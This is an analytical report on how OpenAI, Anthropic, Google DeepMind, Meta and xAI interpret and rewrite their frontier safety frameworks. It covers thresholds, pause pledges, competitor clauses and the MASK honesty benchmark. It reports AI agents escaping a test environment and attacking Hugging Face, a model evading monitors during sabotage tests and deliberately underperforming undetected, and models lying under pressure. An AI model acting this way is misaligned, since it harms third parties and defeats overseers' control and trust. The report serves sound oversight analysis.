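In the same document that introduced the first model affected by the clause, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that it looked as if OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it in time. He didn't find the text ambiguous, and according to Gallagher, neither did the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler.

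The timing and the poor fit with the appendix make this a narrowing rather than a clarification. OpenAI deserves some credit for openness, since it voluntarily disclosed both the ambiguity and the weakness of its monitoring. Its critics drew on these admissions. But it could have amended the clause before the launch and defended the change in public.

The added condition became much less useful to OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, because the agents had worked for days without human direction. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could still argue that the clause didn't apply, since the agents were taking part in an evaluation and the framework doesn't specify whether that counts as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in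 August, acknowledged that the company hadn't been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments with tools, which is closer to what the Midas Project had said in February that it was obliged to do.

### The Critical threshold

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) "of all severity levels" in many hardened, or well-defended, critical systems without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Either capability requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified Critical safeguards.

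#### Did the July models qualify?

Several safety experts thought the models in the Hugging Face attack might have met the definition (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*). Johnston thought a plain reading supported this. Whether they were right depends on the separate parts of the definition.

| Part of the definition | What happened in July | What is open to dispute |
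|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits | The agents used at least one to reach the internet | Very little |
| "All severity levels" | The exploits' full range of severity is unclear | Whether a model must show the most severe kinds |
| Many hardened critical systems | The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face | Whether two systems are "many", and whether either was hardened or critical |
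| No human intervention | The agents worked by themselves for days | Very little |
| Novel strategy (second route) | The attack included a zero-day | How much of the rest was new |
| Only a high-level goal (second route) | The agents were trying to do well on a cyber test | Very little, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face |

Johnston himself pointed out that "all severity levels" left OpenAI room to say that a model must show it can exploit the worst flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system. Taken literally, the phrase is even more demanding, since a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and ignored the minor ones wouldn't qualify, though OpenAI can hardly have meant that.

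But the phrase applies only to the first route, so the second gives critics a better argument. Elsewhere in the same row, OpenAI gives "novel zero-days" as an example of what makes a cyber operation novel, and the July attack involved a zero-day. OpenAI's best remaining answer is that the targets weren't hardened. California's lawsuit might help OpenAI here, because escaping a test environment that was easy to exploit is weaker evidence of the models' ability. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's description of the environment as "flawed and exploitable".

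OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the two models had reached Critical. On August 7 it said it had assessed one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had since deactivated the other, which it never released. OpenAI evidently never rated that model Critical, because it described Astra as the first model to receive that rating.

#### The pause in August

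When OpenAI announced on August 7 that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, it paused only internal activities that didn't yet meet its new security controls. On August 18 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training continued, but the largest planned run remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on August 28.

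On an ordinary reading, a company that continues some training hasn't halted development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to delaying "parts of" Astra's development.

One possible defence for OpenAI is that the duty to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and in early August the company was still unsure whether its model had. This is consistent with the wording, but not with what OpenAI did in February, when it treated similar uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex as enough to apply the High safeguards. The framework also calls for additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical.

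The other defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. The framework doesn't require the company to publish the specification or get outside approval for it. This makes the duty to halt much weaker than it sounds, because staff could in principle write the standard on the evening they discovered the problem and resume work the next morning.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18 it was still only promising a revision, and its September announcement doesn't cite a new version. OpenAI didn't break a promise, because the 2025 statement was only a forecast. But the detailed standards in the existing framework are for High models, so outsiders had no published Critical standard for checking Astra's safeguards.

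#### The designation and release

On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because contamination could have inflated that score, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent, severe flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

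OpenAI could have used the threshold's wording to argue that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" systems, or that Astra hadn't shown exploits of every severity. Instead, its summary of the threshold left out "all severity levels" and replaced "without human intervention" with the looser condition that nobody guides each step. This is the best evidence against the view that OpenAI always interprets its framework in its own favour.

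The timing made this reading less burdensome for OpenAI, though. OpenAI announced the designation in the same post as its judgment that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days before that post and released the model two days after it. So OpenAI never publicly accepted at the same time that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate, which is the situation the duty to halt was written for.

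OpenAI did limit the release, at first letting only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders planned later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, and a flagged task would stop for customers who connect their own software to the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other OpenAI tests, modelled on the July attack, a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

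However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage, and could go undetected when it deliberately did badly on a test. OpenAI responded that these tests pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules overall. That may well justify the release. But the framework's standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no figure set for a Critical model, so OpenAI alone decided that 91.5% was enough.

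### A second framework for the law

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI designates it as its official framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including where it goes beyond the law.

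| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks covered | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
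| Models covered | Releases and major internal systems that might plausibly reach a threshold | Models that meet the legal definitions, once released, and some internal use |
| Duty at the top cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No release unless safeguards bring the risk to an acceptable level |
| Misalignment safeguards for internal use of a High cyber model | Required, with the disputed condition about autonomy | No specific requirement |

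The legal document is broader in some ways. It covers much smaller disasters and adds manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation, and most of its approach to loss of control, exploratory. But it is weaker where the recent disputes arose. Its top cyber tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word but leaves out the duty to halt. OpenAI says only that it "may" approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI wouldn't approve the model otherwise, but doesn't commit the company to stopping development.

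#### Which document can California enforce?

Since May, OpenAI has identified the Frontier Governance Framework as the one SB 53 requires it to follow. If that label determines which framework binds OpenAI, California can't seek a penalty under that duty for OpenAI's failure to halt Astra's development. It would have to show that OpenAI violated the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the weaker document.

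In February, SB 53 probably still enforced the Preparedness Framework, because the second document didn't exist yet. OpenAI's defence at the time depended on what the clause meant. Fortune's reporter, Nolan, gave the Midas Project's view that month that OpenAI's commitments were now legally binding, but in July she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. The later addition of the second document may explain the difference, and both descriptions can be correct for their dates.

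The label might not decide which document is binding, however. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework contains those too. OpenAI also says that the two documents "together" describe its practices, and its legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. The Attorney General could argue that at least those details are binding. California's current suit may not settle this, because its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, as IBTimes UK reports. The separate ban on misleading statements would apply to false claims about the Preparedness Framework whichever document is the official one.

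#### Other developers

Anthropic made this division first, shortly before SB 53 took effect, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher, a critic, describes the compliance document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The arrangement resembles OpenAI's in that the more detailed commitments are in the document that the law doesn't clearly cover.

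Other companies' practices are less clear. Gallagher's article also examines Google and xAI but mentions no second framework at either, and it doesn't assess Meta. A company with only one framework can't make stricter promises in a voluntary document than in its legal one, but it can still word that framework loosely.

#### The case for two documents

OpenAI says the documents do different jobs. The laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways and apply only to models above certain thresholds of computing power. OpenAI wants its own framework to cover any model that might be dangerous, use whatever definitions its researchers find most useful, and change as the science changes. These aims are reasonable, because a small model could be dangerous and a researcher shouldn't need a lawyer's approval to improve a test.

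Any enforceable framework gives a company an incentive to promise less. Using two documents also reduces that incentive, because the company can keep an ambitious promise, such as the duty to halt, public. Staff, journalists and customers can then still hold the company to it.

But this also lets a company earn trust with the strict document while accepting legal liability only under the lenient one. Most readers won't know which is which. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find it compliant, because the document is easy to comply with.

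Different definitions don't require different duties, either. OpenAI copied its Critical threshold into the legal document almost unchanged, so it could have copied the duty to halt as well. If it thought that duty was too rigid to be legally binding, it could have written a more flexible version and explained the difference.

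## Rewriting the framework, and clauses that depend on competitors

If a company can't avoid a rule in its framework by reinterpreting it, it can delete the rule. This power to revise is the hardest test of whether a framework binds, because it defeats most other protections. Even a precise threshold stops constraining a company once the company replaces it. SB 53 lets a company amend its framework without permission. Deception law covers false statements, so it doesn't stop a company from openly announcing a weaker rule.

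A rule that has stood for two years may never have required the company that wrote it to give anything up. Outsiders learn more when a new model is about to make the rule burdensome, because the company must then either obey the rule or rewrite it.

### Telling learning from weakening

A company may rewrite its safety framework because it has learned something or to make things easier for itself. The timing of the change, whether the new text demands more or less, the reasons the company gave, how much notice it gave, and who had to approve the change can help show which.

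The timing of a rewrite is probably the most informative thing about it. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that those safeguards had to meet. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it was meant to stop. The new version excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. Anthropic argued that the misuse it feared would require many people to have access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to provide than a theft. The argument is decent, but it would have been just as good six months earlier, when nobody could have suspected Anthropic of fitting the standard to a launch.

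To judge whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework, one can apply the old and new texts to the same model and compare what they require. The answer isn't always clear. In its framework's first year, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. The longer interval requires fewer tests, but Anthropic said the short one had led to rushed tests that didn't draw out a model's full ability. Outsiders could check this explanation by seeing whether the later tests were more thorough.

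Anthropic gives little notice of changes to its framework. It promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, which is better than the 30 days afterwards that SB 53 allows, but leaves no time for objections. The board still approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can object but cannot veto them.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and what replaced it

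GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still restated that commitment at the start. For example, if a model needed protection against theft by a foreign government, and that protection was a year away, Anthropic would have had to wait.

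The one exception, in a footnote, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures and was creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced the general duty to stop with a table of recommendations to the industry, a roadmap, regular risk reports, and an appendix on competitors.

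In the table, the gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations is widest for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that even a group backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could carry out all its own plans and still be unable to make this argument. It plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, examine its models' behaviour, and improve its testing of safeguards.

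The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic calls public targets and "not hard commitments". One was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing its system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. The case still suggests that a non-binding target can prompt a company to do the work, though it doesn't show that such a target could make the company give up a launch.

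Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that describes its models' dangers and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Some reports must go to outside reviewers.

The appendix contains what remains of the pause pledge. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
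- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safeguards.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The list omits the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. In that case, the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks its rivals create anyway, it must publish a comparison with them and report what it did to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the risk report, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The Trust can therefore veto such a report, but it is only consulted on a new version of the policy, which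 could remove the veto.

The timing of version 3.0 is less suspicious than that of the 2025 security change. Anthropic released it only two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out an earlier research threshold, called AI R&D-4. However, crossing that threshold would have required a written case about misalignment rather than a halt, and Anthropic was already preparing such a case in substance. The more burdensome duties applied at higher levels, and Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached them. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to disclose more but to stop in far fewer circumstances.

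### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next 19 weeks. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most of the changes, and a comparison with version 3.0 shows the effect of the changes.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Defines the research threshold by the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity; states that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too | Mostly clarification |
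| 3.2, April 29 | Lets the Trust request outside review and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 26 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 8 | Narrows the research threshold; limits unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions | Mixed |

Until May, the weapons threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team of experts. It now covers a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that greatly helped a team without replacing the specialist could have met the old definition but wouldn't meet the new one. But the old definition required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one requires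 only the potential for comparable damage.

The research threshold changed more. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. By version 3.4, the pace had to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. If progress averaged 10 points a year on some index but reached 15 in its best stretch, version 3.0 would require 20 points a year and version 3.4 would require 30.

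In the July revision, Anthropic also specified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI merely keeps progress from slowing. For example, AI tools might keep progress at 10 points a year when it would otherwise have fallen to 5. That wouldn't count, even though progress would be twice as fast as without AI, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after this revision. It agrees with Anthropic that the models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the unredacted report implied a pace of 1.97 times the baseline, just short of 2. He adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards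 thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

Anthropic narrowed a threshold just as its models came within a few hundredths of it. The timing looks bad, but the July change probably made no difference, because it excluded steady or slowing progress and METR found that progress had sped up. METR put the rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the increase to AI (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings). The choice of baseline could have mattered more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, documents the new wording in a section on changes to the policy.

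If the revision was meant to keep Anthropic below the threshold, it worked for only four months, because the company said in November that it had met the threshold. Zinner found this statement in the second amendment to a share prospectus, but found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

It isn't clear whether this activates the appendix on competitors, which applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one. Anthropic's finding rested partly on a forecast, and the company didn't say which models it meant or when it expected them. By early November it was already considering another revision, to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The stated purpose suggests a stricter rule, but a revision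 made at the threshold deserves close reading.

### The argument for dropping the pledge

Some critics say Anthropic's staff had described the old policy as tying the company to the mast, so that it would stop even when stopping hurt. Staff did present it as a way to pause. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a list of complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which includes the loss of the unilateral commitment. Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that he thinks count in the company's favour, such as aggressively filtering biological content, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions involved real sacrifices. But they show that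 Anthropic sometimes chooses to make sacrifices, whereas a binding commitment is meant to remove the choice.

Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a "living document", and the text did allow amendments from the start. Anyone who described the policy as a commitment Anthropic could not change was therefore overstating it. Anthropic's argument for the change itself has three steps.

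#### A lone pause doesn't stop rivals

Anthropic says society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development.

This argument is most convincing for misuse. A criminal whom one company turns away can go to another, so the first company's restraint may achieve little. The argument is less convincing for accidents. If two developers each had a 2% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 4%, and a pause by either would cut it to 2%. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether a model's own developer is willing, or required, to hold it back.

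The footnote in version 2.2 already covered reckless rivals by letting Anthropic relax its safeguards once a rival had created the problem. Version 3.0 says that a situation in which pausing alone would do harm "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic gave up the general rule before it needed the exception. The company can fairly reply that it is better to make a change early and in public than during a crisis, but it could have kept the rule and made the exception clearer.

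#### A developer that falls behind loses influence

Anthropic argues that a careful company that pauses would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Research on the most capable models does require access to them, and a company with little revenue can't afford to train them. Calvin quotes Anthropic as saying that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei's account of Anthropic's influence weakens this claim. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. When a recruit joins because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that those companies then usually become much more interested in it. For this to work, Anthropic has to be an attractive employer, but it doesn't have to be first. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei accepts that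 a company can pursue this strategy from second place. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's effort to stay in front pushes its rivals to go faster, so Anthropic helped create some of the pressure it cites against pausing.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. For example, he recently announced a six-week delay to a training run. But if Anthropic can lose weeks or months of its lead and remain influential, protecting its influence is a weak reason to reject every unilateral pause. It is a better reason to reject a pause with no foreseeable end, which the old pledge could have required.

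#### Some duties make sense only if shared

Anthropic concludes from these two claims that a single company shouldn't promise the most demanding safeguards. Its example is SL5, the highest security level on a scale devised by the research institute RAND. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, but RAND considers it "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time its models needed such protection, but they have moved slowly. Anthropic's tests also left it unsure whether models had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.

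Critics can accept all of this and still object that Anthropic could have complied with the old pledge by stopping. The pledge required the company not to train or deploy models that needed defences it couldn't build, and it was written for that situation.

The better reply is that Anthropic wouldn't have stopped anyway. It admits that it could have defined the later safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, and Karnofsky has described the pressure to conclude that a model lacked a dangerous ability. A company under that pressure may distort its tests to preserve its promise, and the public would then lose both reliable tests and the protection the promise was meant to give. If the pledge was going to fail anyway, withdrawing it openly did less damage than pretending to keep it.

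This reply defends Anthropic's candour well, but anyone who makes it concedes the critics' main point, that the policy could not bind the company when that mattered. The three steps support a promise that depends on rivals in some way, but they give no reason why Anthropic should have to wait only when it is clearly ahead or when every rival is demonstrably careful.

### When a conditional promise holds

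A small example shows what such a promise can do. Two developers, A and B, can each either restrain themselves, which means delaying a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, or race. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

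If A promises to restrain itself whatever happens, B gets 3 by restraining itself and 5 by racing, so B races and A gets 0. This is Anthropic's objection to its old pledge. If A instead promises to do whatever B does, and B believes it, B gets 3 by restraining itself and only 1 by racing, so both restrain themselves.

A conditional promise works only if A can see what B is doing. Let p be the chance that A notices B racing in time to respond. B's expected payoff from racing is then 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p, which is less than the 3 it gets from not racing only if p is above one half. A developer that wants its conditional promise to influence rivals therefore needs a good way to observe them, and the rivals need a good way to observe the developer.

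Two conditional promises can also fail together. If companies A and B each promise only to match the other, they keep their promises whether both show restraint or both race. The outcome depends largely on what each does when it doesn't know what the other is doing.

Anthropic's appendix makes continuing the default. Suppose Anthropic has three careful competitors and a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all three only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In the other 66% of cases, the second situation in the appendix wouldn't oblige it to delay, even though all three competitors were careful. A rule that kept the safeguards in place until Anthropic had evidence of a careless competitor would have the opposite default.

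The table covers only the two companies. If most of the harm from a race falls on the public, companies may find racing tolerable even when nobody else does. This is one reason for Anthropic's own view that third parties should govern all developers.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, when it replaced the original "Beta" version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information to support that claim.

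Here the safeguards stay in place while the facts are uncertain, which is the better default. The last condition also limits how far standards can fall, though perhaps not by much. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 90% of attacks and a rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could in principle lower its own to 61% and they would still block more than the rival's. If every developer adopted the same clause, the others could all drop to just above the least careful one. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

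Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and says that the company's own adoption "may depend" on whether others do the same. It doesn't specify what evidence about rivals would let the company relax its safeguards, or by how much.

Meta's framework of the same month defines its thresholds in a way that depends on competitors. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it couldn't reduce the risk. On an ordinary reading, a model doesn't uniquely enable something that a competitor's released model already makes possible. A competitor's careless release can therefore keep Meta's model below the threshold, without Meta having to invoke or announce an exception.

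| Framework | Default when rivals' safeguards are unknown | Limit on how far safeguards can fall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards stay in place | More protective than the careless rival |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No duty to delay, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not stated | None stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | Depends on what other available models can already do | None stated |

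### OpenAI's two rewrites

The April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI couldn't release a model that still scored high for persuasion with its safeguards in place. In 2024 it rated its o1 model medium, one grade below high. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour and a ban on using its products for political campaigning. These may work well against ordinary misuse, but none sets a threshold that would stop a release. Manipulation reappeared only in May 2026, in the company's separate legal framework.

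OpenAI published the revision on April 15, one day before it released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under the new text. In February it had warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. But the revision kept biology, and OpenAI began applying its High safeguards for biology that July. The evidence that OpenAI revised the framework to escape an imminent duty is therefore weak for biology and somewhat stronger for persuasion.

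OpenAI rated Astra Critical without waiting for its second rewrite of the framework, which Constantin reported in August 2026. Its announcement of the rating still linked to the April 2025 revision. That counts in its favour, since it could have changed the definition of Critical first.

There is some doubt about who is responsible for the framework at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

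OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November, but it has changed its practices. On November 18 OpenAI said that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. These measures are stricter than much of the 2025 text, but OpenAI described them in a blog post and could drop them without amending the framework. When the new version appears, the first clause to compare is the duty to halt development at Critical, because OpenAI has now seen with Astra what it might have to give up to obey it.

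## How benchmarks come to have consequences for developers

Companies describe most of their capability thresholds in prose, which leaves room to reinterpret or rewrite them. A benchmark score is harder to dispute, but a developer whose model lied on 72% of the questions in an honesty test would have to act only if somebody had attached a consequence to that score. The developer may have done so in its own framework, legislators may have done so in a statute, or customers may refuse to buy the model.

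### xAI's two limits

xAI went further than most developers in writing test scores into its framework. At first it left the figures open. For a test of practical virology, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave the limit as "X%", with 15% as an example, beside the 22.1% that expert virologists average. It promised to set the real limits later.

Under the final version, which xAI (2025) published on August 20, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied on fewer than half the questions in the honesty benchmark MASK and answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. Neither limit was for virology.

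Even with these limits, xAI didn't specify whether the restricted questions would come with an attack on the model's safeguards. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter that blocks such questions missed 3% of the plain ones about biology, but 20% of those that came with a prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to mislead the system). The result could therefore depend on which questions xAI counted, though these figures don't show that it exceeded its limit, because the model may refuse some questions that the filter misses.

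### How MASK is scored

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to be believed. They wrote 1,500 examples, published 1,000, and withheld the other 500 to detect models that had adapted to the public ones.

Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. The tester first gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, perhaps by asking for a speech that boasts of having almost ended poverty. The tester then asks about the fact neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second AI model records what each reply asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief shown in the other replies.

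If they conflict, the example counts as a lie. If the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief, the example doesn't count as a lie but stays in the total. A model that lies on 490 of 1,000 examples, tells the truth on 300 and dodges 210 therefore has a dishonesty rate of 49%.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure. In one, the model receives private facts and encouragement to tell the user something else. In others, it has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to invent statistics.

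When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result on 86.4%. They also published scores for ten well-known models five months before xAI adopted 50% as its limit, and eight were already below that figure. The lowest score was 26.6%, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the highest was 63%, for xAI's own Grok 2. Most of the industry could therefore meet the limit easily, but xAI could not assume that its own models would.

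### What became of the limit

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% | "Modified" MASK |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 1.9% | MASK-Rectified |

The dispute over Grok Code Fast 1 was about whether the limit applied to a coding model. xAI wrote in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that the score raised no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But earlier in the card, it explained that it had run its usual safety tests because customers could use the model for general chat.

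Grok 4 Fast's result depended on whether reasoning was turned on. *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in the catalogue from which Microsoft sells the model, gives the lying rates for both settings and recommends turning reasoning on to reduce lying. xAI's limit didn't specify which setting it applied to.

Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. On 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016), so a fresh set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the industry's frameworks, recommend two features that xAI's limit lacked. The first is a safety margin in the threshold. The second is a paired measure of how well the safeguards work, which the developer must meet once the model reaches the risk threshold.

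The December 30 version (xAI, 2025) kept both limits and presented the framework as complying with California's SB 53. That arguably turned a benchmark score into a legal limit when the statute's duties began in January 2026. If xAI had then released a model that lied on 55% of MASK, the Attorney General could have argued that the company broke the law. xAI could have defended itself by pointing to its statement that a model's expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark.

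In April, xAI changed the test. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports the 27% on "a modified version of the MASK dataset" without explaining the modification. It compares this with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had given for that model on the original test, so the two scores may come from different tests. xAI reported no score for the model's multi-agent mode, because MASK's instructions interfere with the agents' own, so nobody outside the company could tell whether that mode met the limit.

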